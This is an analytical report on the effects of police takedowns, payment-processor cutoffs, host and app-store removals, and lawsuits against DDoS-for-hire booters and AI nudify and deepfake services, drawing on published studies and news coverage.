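Vu and colleagues looked for a change of attitude in 1,704 Hack Forums posts about booters and police action. Five years earlier, users had mostly mocked the British police as incompetent and treated booters as legal or too trivial to investigate. By 2023 such claims were much less common, and users warned one another about arrest and the NCA's traps. Weekly messages in the seized booters' Telegram channels fell from about 1,000 to 300 in the two months after the December seizures. The day after the seizures, one operator wrote that the income was too risky to last, and in March another message offered a booter's source code for sale.

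The researchers say that few posts expressed fear of arrest. Hack Forums is also no longer a major source of booter customers, so its members may have become more afraid of arrest while the people buying attacks did not. Attacks recovered even as fear among the forum's members grew. The most likely explanation is that the campaign deterred some casual users and a few operators, but enough other people kept buying attacks, or started to, for the number of attacks to recover.

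### A few large suppliers

The seized sites also let researchers measure the resale of attack power. Small booters send their customers' orders to larger ones through an API, and those orders kept arriving at the warning page after the seizures. Ten suppliers received 97% of them. Orders fell from about 1,400 a day to fewer than 300 within a week, as resellers changed supplier or noticed that the attacks had stopped. Some took much longer, and one user's software was still requesting three-hour attacks months later, apparently without anybody checking whether they worked.

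Supply this concentrated looks vulnerable to takedowns, and the 2018 operation showed that removing a supplier can disable booters that police have never investigated. But the 97% describes only the suppliers whose domains police had seized. It doesn't cover the two big booters that survived, or show how quickly a reseller can switch suppliers. Attacks recovered within weeks, so enough suppliers evidently remained.

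### Operation PowerOFF in 2026

Operation PowerOFF is a continuing international police campaign against booters. In December 2024, police seized another 27 booters, arrested three operators and identified 300 users for further action.

The campaign grew much larger in April 2026, when 21 countries took part in a week of coordinated action. The Hacker News reports that authorities took down 53 domains, arrested four people, issued 25 search warrants and obtained databases of more than three million user accounts. They also sent users more than 75,000 warning emails and letters, according to a Europol statement quoted in Security Affairs' *Operation PowerOFF*.

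The warnings mark a shift in enforcement towards customers, who had previously faced little risk. The databases held 40 accounts for every warning sent, but many of those accounts are probably duplicates or long abandoned, so the share of active customers warned may be much higher than one in 40.

American authorities seized eight of the domains and searched the servers behind some of the sites, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Alaska, in *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown on DDoS-for-hire*. The searches matter because Kopp and colleagues had criticised earlier operations for seizing web addresses but leaving the attack infrastructure alone. American authorities and the Dutch police also launched new search advertisements, despite the mixed results of earlier European campaigns.

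On 15 September 2026 the US Justice Department seized NightmareStresser, which called itself the longest-running DDoS-for-hire service. The site had already lost a domain to police in 2022 but stayed in business for almost four more years. By 2026 it had more than 550,000 users and advertised prices from €25 to €19,999, according to Greig (2026), in *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*. Greig writes that customers used it for hundreds of attacks after 2022, while Markovic (2026), in *FBI takes down one of the longest-running DDoS-for-hire services*, puts the number in the hundreds of thousands. The higher number is more plausible for a site of that size.

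The 2026 announcements give the numbers of domains, arrests and letters, but not of attacks. Given the results from 2022 and 2023, we shouldn't assume that a larger operation has had a longer effect until researchers have looked at the honeypot data.

### Would the same measures work against AI sellers?

To generate traffic for each order, a booter needs servers that will send packets with forged addresses and a regularly updated list of reflectors. If police seize the servers, the attacks stop, at least until the operator rents new ones or buys capacity from another booter. A person who makes fake nudes with a downloaded model needs only a computer and a way to talk to buyers. If that seller's website were taken down, the seller would lose new customers, perhaps as many as the booters lost, but could still finish every existing order.

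A reseller of access to ChatGPT or Claude is more exposed than a booter site, because the model runs on the developer's machines. The developer can cancel stolen keys every day without a warrant, whereas police regarded two rounds of booter seizures in five months as fast. Finding the right accounts to close is difficult, however, because resellers also have many harmless customers.

Nudify apps that run as websites are probably the closest match to booters. Some of these apps supply others, just as large booters rent attack power to other booters, so closing one supplier could stop several apps at once. But booters that lost a supplier soon found another or were replaced by new competitors, and a new nudify app can start with a free model.

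Warnings may carry over to AI misuse better than seizures do. Like a teenager searching for a booter, one searching for an app to make a fake nude of a classmate may not know that using it is a crime in many places. Police could show both the same kind of advertisement. They could also run a decoy app that displays a warning when someone tries to upload a photograph, as long as it never stores the picture or creates a fake. Warnings would do little to deter the people who run scam compounds, because they already know they are breaking the law.

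Police will find it harder to tell whether their actions against AI misuse worked than they did with DDoS attacks, because no honeypot can record a picture that someone makes at home and sends to three friends. Developers could count the requests they block and hosts could count the apps they remove, but neither would see what happens on private computers. Without honeypots, the December 2022 operation against DDoS-for-hire sites would have looked like a clear success, with 49 domains seized, several arrests and a collapse in visits to the sites.

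Even a takedown with the same effect on sales would do less good against sexual deepfakes. DDoS attacks from booters typically last five to ten minutes and often matter only at a particular moment. A pupil who can't disrupt an online exam on the day has little reason to try six weeks later, so a short interruption prevents some attacks permanently. Fraud is similar, because a scammer who loses a live face-swapping tool for six weeks also loses six weeks of calls. But someone who wants a fake nude of a former partner can order it when the apps return, and it will do the same damage then. The interruption prevents this only if the buyer loses interest in the meantime, and it doesn't remove pictures already in circulation.

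## What happens when payment companies cut a market off?

A payment company can leave a site online with no easy way to collect money. After police seize a booter's web address, by comparison, customers can still pay once they find the new one. Researchers have measured how losing payment services affected sellers of counterfeit goods and a large booter. Since 2025, payment companies have put similar pressure on websites that host AI image models.

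### How a card payment reaches the seller

A card purchase involves at least five parties. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) describe the steps in *Priceless*, a study of online shops selling counterfeit medicines and software. The buyer types a card number into the seller's website. The seller sends the number and the price to the acquiring bank, which holds the seller's merchant account. The acquiring bank uses a card network such as Visa or Mastercard to ask the bank that issued the buyer's card to approve the payment. The issuing bank can look at the buyer's balance, the seller's country and a code for the seller's type of business. If it approves, it sets the money aside and usually transfers it about a day later. Many sellers deal with a payment processor or a reseller of accounts and have little contact with the acquiring bank.

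The acquiring bank takes on a risk because buyers can dispute a charge many months later, and if the seller has disappeared by then, the bank has to return the money. Many banks therefore refuse "high-risk" businesses such as online pharmacies and pornography.

Banks and processors that do accept these businesses charge them high fees. An ordinary shop might pay less than 2% of each sale, while a high-risk online seller might pay 10% or more, plus up to $2 per transaction. The provider also commonly holds back 10% of the seller's revenue for three to six months to cover disputes and fines. With a six-month hold, a seller taking $100,000 a month would have about $60,000 held back at any time. If the provider closes the account because of illegal sales, the seller can lose all of that money, as well as its income until it finds another bank.

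### Three banks behind most of the spam

Few banks were willing to serve the shops that advertised through spam. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion web links from three months of spam in 2010 and traced the businesses selling medicines, replica luxury goods and pirated software.

In one example, a network of hijacked computers sent an email advertising Viagra. The link led to a shop with a Russian web address, hosted on a machine in Brazil. The payment page came from Turkey, and the seller's bank was in Azerbaijan. The order arrived from India ten days later.

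The researchers attempted 120 purchases, and 76 received a bank's approval. Only 13 acquiring banks handled those 76 payments. Three of the banks served the shops behind more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods. The 95% figure assumes that every shop in the same sales network used the same bank, which was true of nearly all the test purchases.

Web addresses were concentrated too, since one Russian company had registered almost 40% of those in the study, but a new address could cost less than a dollar. The banks were a choke point because sellers could not replace them as easily. A new merchant account took days or weeks to arrange, and the researchers could not find even a middleman who would supply one in less than five days. Over another four months of orders, many sellers changed banks, but only one bank appeared that the researchers had not seen before.

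Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American banks refuse certain card payments to the acquiring banks that served spammers. A few undercover purchases would keep the list of acquiring banks up to date, and the researchers thought this could be done faster than sellers could find new banks. American card issuers had already blocked some online gambling payments in much the same way.

Cards also made the illegal shops more reliable. Of the 56 orders for which a shop took payment, 49 arrived, and some of the other seven may have come after the researchers gave up their mailbox. When Lin and colleagues paid ten sellers of dark AI services, three delivered nothing. Card customers, unlike those who pay in cryptocurrency, can dispute a charge through their bank. A shop that cheats them risks so many disputes that it loses its merchant account, so a card gives the buyer some of the protection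 of escrow.

A payment cut-off can therefore raise the cost of buying even if the advertised price stays the same. In an invented example, a job costs $20, ordering it takes effort worth $5, and one seller in ten cheats. A successful job then costs about $28 on average. If buying cryptocurrency adds effort worth another $10, and three sellers in ten cheat once buyers can't dispute a charge, the average rises to $50. A seller might lose customers this way while still being able to take payment.

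### What complaints to Visa achieved

By 2011, companies whose products the shops counterfeited had begun to use this weakness. A company would buy a counterfeit of its product from a shop and report the shop to the card network, which would identify the acquiring bank and tell it to act or pay a fine. In June 2011 Visa also explicitly classed online pharmacies as high-risk and required banks to have $100 million in capital before signing up new online sellers in that class.

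McCoy and colleagues followed 25 networks of pharmacy shops and 15 of software shops for about two years. They placed 429 successful orders and obtained records of roughly 170 complaints. In nearly all cases, the seller stopped using the payment account within 30 days of a complaint.

The table shows what happened to the researchers' next order after a merchant account went out of use. The percentages come from the paper's counts.

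| Type of shop | Had anyone complained? | Accounts | Next order used the same bank | Next order used a different bank | No further successful order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | No | 141 | 35% | 47% | 18% |
| Pharmacy | Yes | 32 | 9% | 78% | 13% |
| Software | No | 44 | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| Software | Yes | 16 | 13% | 50% | 38% |

Complaints clearly drove sellers away from their banks. But pharmacies that faced a complaint were no more likely to stop taking cards than those that lost an account for some other reason. Among software shops, those that faced a complaint were about twice as likely to stop, although only 16 accounts in this comparison had complaints. Some shops that seemed to have closed may have recognised the researchers and refused their orders.

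The software campaign probably did better because one large software maker complained about every network and then about each new account. Any bank that took on such a seller could expect trouble within weeks. In November 2011 the operators of one network told their advertisers that their bank had stopped working and that they were closing while they looked for another. A member of a Russian-language forum soon wrote that all the software networks had closed.

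Two networks that sold counterfeits kept their payment accounts by removing the complaining company's products and switching to other brands. This worked because the card networks' rules let a company complain only about sales of its own products.

Some pharmacies tried to keep investigators out by telephoning new customers or asking for a scan of their identity card, which also put off real buyers. After one network started asking for photo ID, an advertiser said that only about a tenth of the orders he brought in were going through. Sellers also disguised what they sold. Roughly 10% of pharmacy payments carried the wrong business code in 2010, rising to nearly 70% in the last two months of the study. One software network took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency.

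These disguises kept some shops open but made each account easier to close. Once a bank learned that a supposed car rental agency was selling software, it could act without waiting for the right company to complain.

### PayPal and a large booter

In 2015 researchers posed as customers of 23 booters to find the PayPal accounts they used, and PayPal began to close the accounts and seize the balances. The average account had lasted about eight days before the campaign and lasted about three days during it. Seven of the booters shut down.

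One target was vDOS, whose customer database later leaked. In *Booted*, Brunt, Pandey and McCoy used the database to see what customers had paid before and after PayPal acted. vDOS took more than $597,000 over two years and launched 915,000 attacks, so customers paid about 65 cents per attack on average.

Its revenue was still growing when PayPal intervened. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2017), monthly revenue peaked at more than $42,000 just before the campaign and had fallen to a little over $20,000 by the end of the data. In August 2015, PayPal payments were $12,458 (44%) below the average for the previous five months. Bitcoin payments rose by $6,360, offsetting only about half of the loss.

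vDOS then tried other companies that could take cards. They brought in $18,167 in September 2015, but most closed its accounts before long, probably because they had found out what it sold. By June 2016 this income was down to $1,700, and in July vDOS accepted only Bitcoin.

Pandey, Brunt and McCoy found in *Undermining Cybercrime* that customers who had paid through PayPal and similar services were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin. But vDOS's Bitcoin income roughly doubled between the start of the campaign and the end of the data. Some of that growth probably came from new customers who were comfortable with Bitcoin, so the campaign may have changed who bought attacks as well as how many people did.

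vDOS launched just under 100,000 attacks a month at the highest point in the data and just under 60,000 in the last month, a fall of 40%. The researchers had incomplete records of attacks and probably missed the true peak. They also had no similar booter that PayPal had left alone, so they could not rule out other reasons for the decline. Some lost customers may have gone elsewhere, although PayPal was closing other booters' accounts too.

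An anonymous commenter on the KrebsOnSecurity article argued that vDOS's owners might have ended up better off. The commenter wrote that PayPal had been freezing their accounts for years, so they had received less than half of the money. $20,000 in Bitcoin could therefore be worth more to them than $40,000 in PayPal payments. Nobody has confirmed this, but the database doesn't rule it out, because it records what customers paid rather than what the owners kept. The number of attacks matters more to the victims than the owners' income.

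vDOS's revenue stayed down for nearly a year, whereas the police seizures of December 2022 reduced overall attack numbers for about six weeks at most. One site's income is not comparable with attacks across the whole market. Still, persistence probably helped. PayPal could keep closing accounts as researchers reported them, while police seized web addresses in occasional large operations.

### Civitai loses its card payments

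Unlike vDOS, Civitai had a legal business to lose. It was an American company with investors, and most activity on its site did not involve deepfakes of real people. Customers could buy memberships and its Buzz currency by card.

In spring 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned content about incest, self-harm and several fetishes, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It also banned pictures of guns pointed at people. This first round of changes did not ban models of real people, which can be used to make deepfakes of women, but Civitai made them harder to find and stopped their makers earning money from them.

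The changes did not satisfy the processor. On 20 May, Civitai announced in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that it would lose card payments three days later. It blamed payment companies that treat generative AI sites as high-risk, especially those that allow adult content from users. The processor, which Civitai did not name, then left a day early without warning.

Civitai encouraged users to buy a year's membership or a large pack of Buzz while they still could. It planned to accept cryptocurrency within days and American bank transfers the following week. The company said it had enough money to last for months, but expected to have less to share with the creators of its models, whom it paid from the previous month's revenue.

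Later that week, Civitai banned all models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company partly attributed the decision to new laws in the United States and Europe. But the article also quotes Civitai telling users that it had to impose the ban that week to continue talks with specialist payment companies. That deadline makes payment pressure the best explanation for the timing, even if the new laws would eventually have led to a ban.

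Civitai made its biggest concession after losing its card processor, in the hope of attracting a new one. A user asked why it didn't restore the old rules, since obeying had achieved nothing. Civitai replied that restoring them would immediately end its chances of accepting cards again. Card payments later returned for a restricted version of the site.

Payment companies can also affect goods that nobody pays for. Many LoRAs on Civitai were free, so there was no sale for a payment company to refuse. But Civitai needed income from other customers, and it removed the LoRAs to protect that income.

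Tensor.Art, a competing site, followed in July. It had different owners and servers from Civitai but also needed Visa and Mastercard. Its tool for copying models from Civitai made it an obvious place for users to go. *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* (404 Media, 2025) reports that Tensor.Art announced "temporary" restrictions on pornography and on models of celebrities, and switched off the copying tool. The article quotes the site as blaming requirements from card organisations and the controversy over real people on Civitai.

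### Where did the banned models go?

Users began working together on Discord, a chat service, to save models when Civitai first said that payment companies wanted changes, and they worked faster once it announced that it would ban models of real people. Civitai gave the original uploaders a short time to retrieve their files. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had put more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, one of the main websites for sharing AI models.

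It is hard to tell how much of the collection survived. The counts in *Deepfakes on Demand* imply that users had uploaded about 34,000 "Celebrity" models to Civitai. If most were still there in May 2025, the archive on Hugging Face held roughly one in seven. But users probably saved the popular ones first, and some kept private copies. Losing 29,000 rarely downloaded models would matter less than losing the 100 most popular.

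Medeiros and colleagues found that mentions of LoRAs, models and other resources in one long-running 4chan thread also rose briefly in July and August 2025. They suggest that Civitai's ban may have pushed the sharing of these resources onto 4chan.

The timing alone can't establish that the ban caused the rise in resource sharing. The data begin on 9 June, more than two weeks after Civitai announced the ban, so they don't show how often people shared resources beforehand. The rise also came about two months after the ban, and closer to Tensor.Art's restrictions. MrDeepFakes had closed in early May, and its former users may have needed somewhere new to find tools.

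The users' comments are better evidence. One user wrote in July that people had been making new private LoRAs since Civitai banned celebrity models, but couldn't find LoRAs of two particular women. So the ban moved some activity elsewhere, but it also left at least one person without LoRAs that would probably have been easy to find in April.

Payment companies had no control over part of the new supply. Guides in the 4chan thread linked to 156 LoRAs of 141 famous women through torrents, which let users download files from one another's computers without needing a business to run the system. Many of the guides had disappeared by the time the researchers submitted their paper, but anyone who had already downloaded the files could share them again.

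Restocking by users would also explain the brief rise. A person who has found the LoRAs they want doesn't need to keep asking for them, so the fall after August isn't evidence that people were making fewer deepfakes.

Payment pressure seems to have affected casual users most. Someone browsing Civitai could come across an AI model of an actress and use it on the site. After the ban, they had to know about an archive or ask on 4chan, and perhaps learn to run the software on their own computer. Many of the people who later used Grok to undress strangers in photos would probably not have gone to that trouble.

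### Could complaints cut off nudify apps?

Payment cutoffs should hurt nudify apps more than people who share LoRAs, because the apps' operators run them for money and pay for computing every time a customer makes an image. Indicator estimates that 85 of these sites make $36 million a year in total. If their revenue fell by the same proportion as vDOS's, they would make about $17 million. This assumes that the apps depend on cards and similar services as heavily as vDOS depended on PayPal. Cryptocurrency is also more familiar than it was in 2015, so more customers might switch to it.

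The method that worked against counterfeit software would suit these apps quite well. An investigator could buy a small pack of credits by card and find out which bank received the money without uploading a photograph. The purchase would give the operator a few dollars, but it wouldn't create a fake image of anybody.

Selling credits hides what customers use them for, and an app can tell a bank, with partial truth, that it is photo-editing software. An investigator would therefore need to show the bank the website as well as the payment record. If several apps resell one service, the investigator would also have to find the supplier's account.

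It is less clear who would make the complaints. A software company knows its own products, loses money when people copy them and has lawyers. A woman shown in a fake nude may never learn which app produced it, and she can't make test purchases from dozens of sites every month. Public officials could do this work instead. In August 2025, US state attorneys general wrote to payment companies about sexual deepfakes. The results from 2011 suggest that officials would need to target every app and keep complaining about new accounts, because a single round of complaints would mostly send the apps to different banks.

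Visa and Mastercard have much less influence over suppliers of AI fraud tools such as Haotian, which take cryptocurrency. Tether is the nearest equivalent to a card network for these suppliers. But if Tether freezes its funds, a marketplace can switch to another cryptocurrency, as Xinbi planned to do. That is easier than finding a new bank willing to handle illegal card sales.

### Who decides what people may buy?

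Payment companies can cut off legal businesses as well as nudify apps. In July 2025 Itch.io, a website where independent developers publish games, hid much of its adult content from search under pressure from payment companies. Steam, a much larger games shop, had just removed hundreds of games, many with themes such as incest.

In 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games*, Naomi Clark, who chairs New York University's games programme, says few people were defending the games Steam removed. She is concerned that nobody knew exactly what the rules covered. Itch.io hid every game marked as sensitive, including ones with no sexual content. One was an award-winning autobiographical game by a former student of Clark's about having an eating disorder as a teenager. Clark calls the result an "extralegal mess" without accountability or transparency, and fears that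 campaigners could use the same method against games about gay and transgender people.

Sex workers faced this problem much earlier. Stripe, a large payment processor, prohibits adult businesses. In a survey by the Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade association, nearly a quarter of adult workers and businesses said Stripe had banned them. The association told 404 Media (*Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn*) that this figure understates the problem, because most sex workers don't try to use Stripe. Those who can't get ordinary payment services have to sell through platforms that take a much larger share of their income.

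Performers who made legal pornography with their own bodies could not use Stripe, but in September 2023 the company was handling payments for Civitai and for Mage.Space, a site where subscribers paid $4 or $15 a month to generate sexual images. Mage.Space's rules prohibited non-consensual deepfakes, but the site could produce fakes of those performers, and reporters easily found sexual images of celebrities there.

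The economics of card processing help explain such mistakes. At its standard rate, Stripe would earn about 42 cents from a $4 subscription. That doesn't justify much staff time to decide whether one small seller is harmful, so a processor has reason to ignore a site until somebody complains and then refuse the whole category, which mostly hurts legal sellers.

One reply to the objection is that payment companies should base their rules on consent instead of sexual content. 404 Media draws this distinction in its introduction to the interview with Clark. People used Civitai's models to harm particular women, whereas the games on Steam, however unpleasant, did not harm any specific person. A rule against sexual images of identifiable people without their consent would have covered those models but not the games, and it would have let adult performers sell images of themselves.

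Such a rule is hard to apply to a LoRA of a real person, which may contain nothing sexual in itself. Civitai could not verify consent either, so it banned all models of real people. The ban was simple to enforce, but it also removed models that people used for harmless portraits or political satire. The rule is easier to apply to nudify apps because their purpose is to undress someone in a photograph. A payment company could require proof that the person in each picture had agreed, and few of the apps could provide it.

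Another reply is that payment companies don't have to invent their own standard. The 2011 complaints were about counterfeit goods, and each identified a particular shop and relied on evidence from a purchase. The EU's new ban on AI systems for making non-consensual intimate images gives payment companies a similar basis for acting. A processor that refuses a nudify app on that ground is applying a law that elected politicians passed, unlike one that objects to hypnosis or diapers.

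This answers the complaint about vague rules better than the complaint about fairness. Even when a rule is clear, a seller can be innocent of breaking it, and closing its account may ruin the business before anybody checks. Payment companies could tell sellers which rule they had broken, show them the evidence and give them time to respond. That time could be very short for an app that openly advertises undressing women. Civitai had three days' notice but lost one of those days.

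## What happens when hosts, app stores and advertisers withdraw, or sellers face the law?

Besides payment companies, nudify apps depend on other ordinary businesses to keep their websites online, log customers in and bring in visitors. In *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, Lakatos and Mantzarlis examined the 85 sites behind Indicator's $36 million revenue estimate. Based on the source code, Amazon or Cloudflare appeared to provide hosting or content delivery for 62 of them. Customers could log in to 53 with a Google account.

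ISD surveyed 181 sites in March 2026 and found a similar pattern. Cloudflare served 104 of them, and Vercel, a hosting company, served 28. Namecheap had registered the web addresses of 65. ISD does not suggest that these companies knew what their customers were selling, but Indicator had published its audit the year before. Indicator's later article, *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*, looked at ten leading sites in late 2025 and found that five used Cloudflare and six accepted Google logins.

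### How quickly can an app replace its suppliers?

Cloudflare routes a website's traffic through its own machines, which deliver pages quickly, hide the address of the server that runs the site, and absorb denial-of-service attacks. An operator who loses this service can switch to a competitor within hours. Moving to a new host may take longer, but ISD points out that the most common software behind these sites is easy to set up elsewhere. A site that loses Google sign-in can ask customers for an email address and a password instead.

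The times in the table are rough estimates based on how each service works, since nobody has timed nudify apps making these changes. The shares come from ISD, except the Google sign-in share, which comes from Lakatos and Mantzarlis.

| Service | Main supplier and share of sites | Likely time to replace | What the operator loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web address | Namecheap, 36% | Minutes | Visitors who know only the old address |
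| Security certificate | Google, 58% | Minutes | Visitors put off by browser warnings |
| Content delivery | Cloudflare, 58% | Hours | Protection from attacks |
| Sign-in | Google, 62% | Hours | A quick way for customers to register |
| Hosting | Vercel, 16% | Hours to days | Sales while the site is down |
| App-store listing | Apple and Google | Weeks, if at all | Customers who look for apps only there |

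Losing its web address may do a site the most damage, even though a new one costs only a few dollars. About 52% of visits to the ten busiest sites in ISD's sample were direct, which usually means that people typed the address or used a bookmark. Those visits fail until customers learn the new address. When booters returned at new addresses after the December 2022 seizures, they had 80–90% less traffic than before.

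Nudify operators seem to prepare for such losses. ISD looked closely at 28 of the sites and, partly by matching their browser-tab icons, found at least 12 groups of web addresses that appeared to share an operator. Some Telegram bots tell users in advance where to find a replacement if Telegram removes them. Closing one site may therefore only send its customers to another run by the same operator.

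Shared ownership can also let suppliers close several sites at once. Ten of the web addresses led to a single Vercel hosting address, so Vercel could have found and closed all ten together. ISD argues that a few large companies could disrupt much of the market, but only if they coordinated and kept going. When one company acts alone, the customers it drops mostly move to its competitors.

### Where did MrDeepFakes' users go?

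MrDeepFakes owed its own success to an earlier closure. In February 2018 Reddit banned a deepfake community with more than 90,000 subscribers. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note that MrDeepFakes launched about a week later, and according to Ding and colleagues, many of the banned community's members moved there. By November 2023 videos on MrDeepFakes had more than 1.5 billion views.

When MrDeepFakes closed in May 2025, its operators blamed data loss and the departure of a service provider. They promised not to relaunch and warned that any site claiming to be a new MrDeepFakes would be fake, according to NPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025). 404 Media could not establish which provider had left or why (*Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet*).

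If the operators told the truth, the lost data probably mattered as much as the lost provider, because with a complete backup of the videos they could have moved the site to another host. They may have had other reasons to stop. Congress was about to make their business riskier, and CBC News journalists had been investigating who ran the site.

Nobody has traced what happened to the 43,000 videos or the paid requests. The best evidence on users comes from the three forums that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro followed. The table shows how far weekly activity was above or below what they would have expected from each site's other pornography.

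| Forum section | Difference in posts per week | Difference in newly active contributors per week | Rank among the site's sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | +737 | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | +103 | +11 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | +17 | No reliable estimate | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | −65 | No reliable estimate | 8th of 48 |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | Unknown (users are anonymous) | 1st of 10 |

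The ranks for posts show how unusual each change was. The researchers repeated the calculation for each site's other sections, treating each in turn as the one affected by the law and the closure. On Website A, no other section departed further from its expected path. The 4chan result is weaker because, with ten sections, any one has a one-in-ten chance of ranking first. The two changes that ranked in the middle could easily be due to chance.

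The increases are too large to have come only from former MrDeepFakes users. MrDeepFakes had about 48,700 posts in seven years, or roughly 130 a week, while Website A alone gained more than five times that many a week. Website A also gained about 2,560 newly active contributors in the 23 weeks after the law passed the House, compared with 1,880 contributors in MrDeepFakes' entire history. These comparisons are imperfect because a post on Website A may be a single picture, and the researchers counted people as newly active again if they returned after two months away.

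Better AI tools probably caused much of the growth. They make deepfakes easier to produce but have little effect on how most other pornography is made, so the comparison with other sections can't remove their effect. Website B had also only recently introduced its "AI-generated" label, and many of the pictures with that label may not show a real person.

The 4chan section is a poor substitute for MrDeepFakes' paid trade. The researchers read 1,000 opening posts and found that 86.1% were requests for deepfakes, mostly of private individuals such as girlfriends, colleagues and classmates, whereas MrDeepFakes' paying customers mostly wanted celebrities. Some of those customers may have moved to Fiverr or to private deals with makers they already knew. The rise in free requests therefore doesn't show that paid commissions recovered.

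### Can platforms cut apps off from their customers?

Companies can also leave an app online but make it harder to find. ISD used Similarweb's estimates to see how people reached the ten busiest sites, which had 161 million visits from December 2025 to February 2026.

| Route to the site | Visits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 84.5 million | 52.5% |
| Unpaid search results | 40.3 million | 25.0% |
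| Links on other websites | 26.0 million | 16.1% |
| Social media | 5.8 million | 3.6% |
| Display advertisements | 4.4 million | 2.7% |

These figures probably understate how much advertisements matter. Someone who finds an app through an advertisement and later types its address ten times adds one visit to the last row and ten to the first. Removing advertisements might therefore have little effect on traffic at first but a larger one over several months, as existing customers leave and fewer new ones replace them.

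In June 2025 Meta sued the company behind CrushAI, a nudify app, over its advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and promised to crack down on others. Yet Indicator found at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 nudify tools that had run since 10 September. It counted more than 25,000 over the whole year. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* later reported at least 4,431 that had appeared since 4 December.

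The counts show that an app's operator could still easily buy advertisements after the lawsuit. They don't show whether Meta's efforts reduced the number of advertisements, because there is no comparable figure for the months before it. Some of the later advertisements led to services that failed to produce the promised nudes, so part of the remaining advertising may come from scammers.

Free promotion is harder to stop. ISD found that 3,674 accounts on X had posted links to one nudify tool more than 7,000 times, about twice each, so banning one account would achieve little, as on Reddit. YouTube sent more visitors to the ten sites than any other social network, about 1.8 million in three months, although its rules forbid links to sexually explicit sites.

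The app stores offer a clearer case of removal. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a research group that ISD cites, identified 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's App Store that could undress women in photographs. The apps had more than 705 million downloads and had earned $117 million. Many customers probably wanted ordinary photo editing, so neither total measures demand for fake nudes.

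Apple and Google removed most of those apps. ISD still found many nudify apps in both stores that March, but the same searches returned none in June. A month later, San Francisco's city attorney demanded that Apple remove eight apps and Google five, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026). Most likely, the stores had removed apps that openly advertised undressing but missed some that called themselves photo editors or face-swapping tools.

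Apple's and Google's app stores also sell Telegram Stars, a currency spent inside Telegram. At least four of the 28 sites that ISD examined in detail accepted Stars, as did most of the nudify bots on Telegram. The two companies can therefore still process payments for fake nudes after removing every nudify app from their stores.

Search companies have more influence over traffic than advertisers do, but nobody has measured what happens when they remove nudify apps from their results. ISD searched Google, Bing and Yahoo for common terms and found links to the apps on the first page of each. The top results also included articles ranking the "best" apps, one of them on a website about crochet, which a search company would have to remove too. By contrast, six leading chatbots, including Grok, refused to provide a list of apps.

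If every visitor who came from a search gave up, the ten sites would lose a quarter of their visits. If those who followed links from other websites also gave up, the loss would reach 41%. Some of these people would find another route, but some people who now visit directly would never have discovered the site without a search or link.

Total traffic gives little sign that the actions of 2025 worked. The ten leading sites in Indicator's data had more than 10 million visits in October, 4% more than six months earlier. In those six months, MrDeepFakes had closed, the Take It Down Act had become law and Meta had sued CrushAI's owner. Traffic might have grown faster without these actions. ISD reported a much higher total for the following winter, but it chose different sites and included general editing tools that people can misuse, so the difference doesn't show that traffic surged.

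### San Francisco's lawsuit against the operators

In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudify sites. His office found that the sites had more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024). His deputy told the newspaper that a fake nude carries no mark showing which site made it. So a victim usually can't tell whom to sue, but a city can investigate the sites without starting from a particular image.

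The operators had hidden their identities, but Chiu's office tracked some of them down by contacting the search and payment companies they used, as ABC7 News' *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites using AI* reports. Such companies' records can identify an app's owner, which is another reason not to judge the companies only by whether they cut the app off. Investigators may lose that source if the app has already moved to cryptocurrency and an offshore host.

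One operator, Briver, agreed to pay $100,000 and accepted a permanent ban on running such sites, according to the Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025). If Indicator's revenue estimate is right, an average nudify site earns that much in about three months. The payment alone would not discourage a successful operator, so the ban probably matters more.

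By February 2026 San Francisco had sued the operators of 22 sites. Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, reports that the city had formally notified eight defendants, settled with two, and expected to win against three more because they had not responded. Eleven sites were no longer available, at least in California, but a site that blocks Californians can still operate elsewhere.

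### Whom do the laws cover?

San Francisco targeted the people who supply the tool, while the main US federal law, the Take It Down Act, deals with publication of the images. Under the Act, publishing a non-consensual sexual deepfake carries up to two years in prison. The Act also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a report and allows the authorities to seize property used in the crime, according to Malwarebytes' *Deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds* (2026).

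The table compares it with three British laws. ISD describes the British provisions.

| Law | Person who posts a fake | Person who makes or orders one | Seller of the tool | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act 2025 | Yes | No | No | Yes, since May 2026 |
| UK Online Safety Act 2023 | Yes | No | No | Yes, but app stores have fewer duties |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | No | Yes, since February 2026 | No | No |
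| UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, 48 hours to remove images |

The criminal part of the US law covers publishing the picture, so a nudify app can avoid it by sending the picture only to the customer. The customer commits the crime by posting it, but if the customer keeps it private, nothing has been published, even though the operator has sold a fake nude of a woman who never agreed to it.

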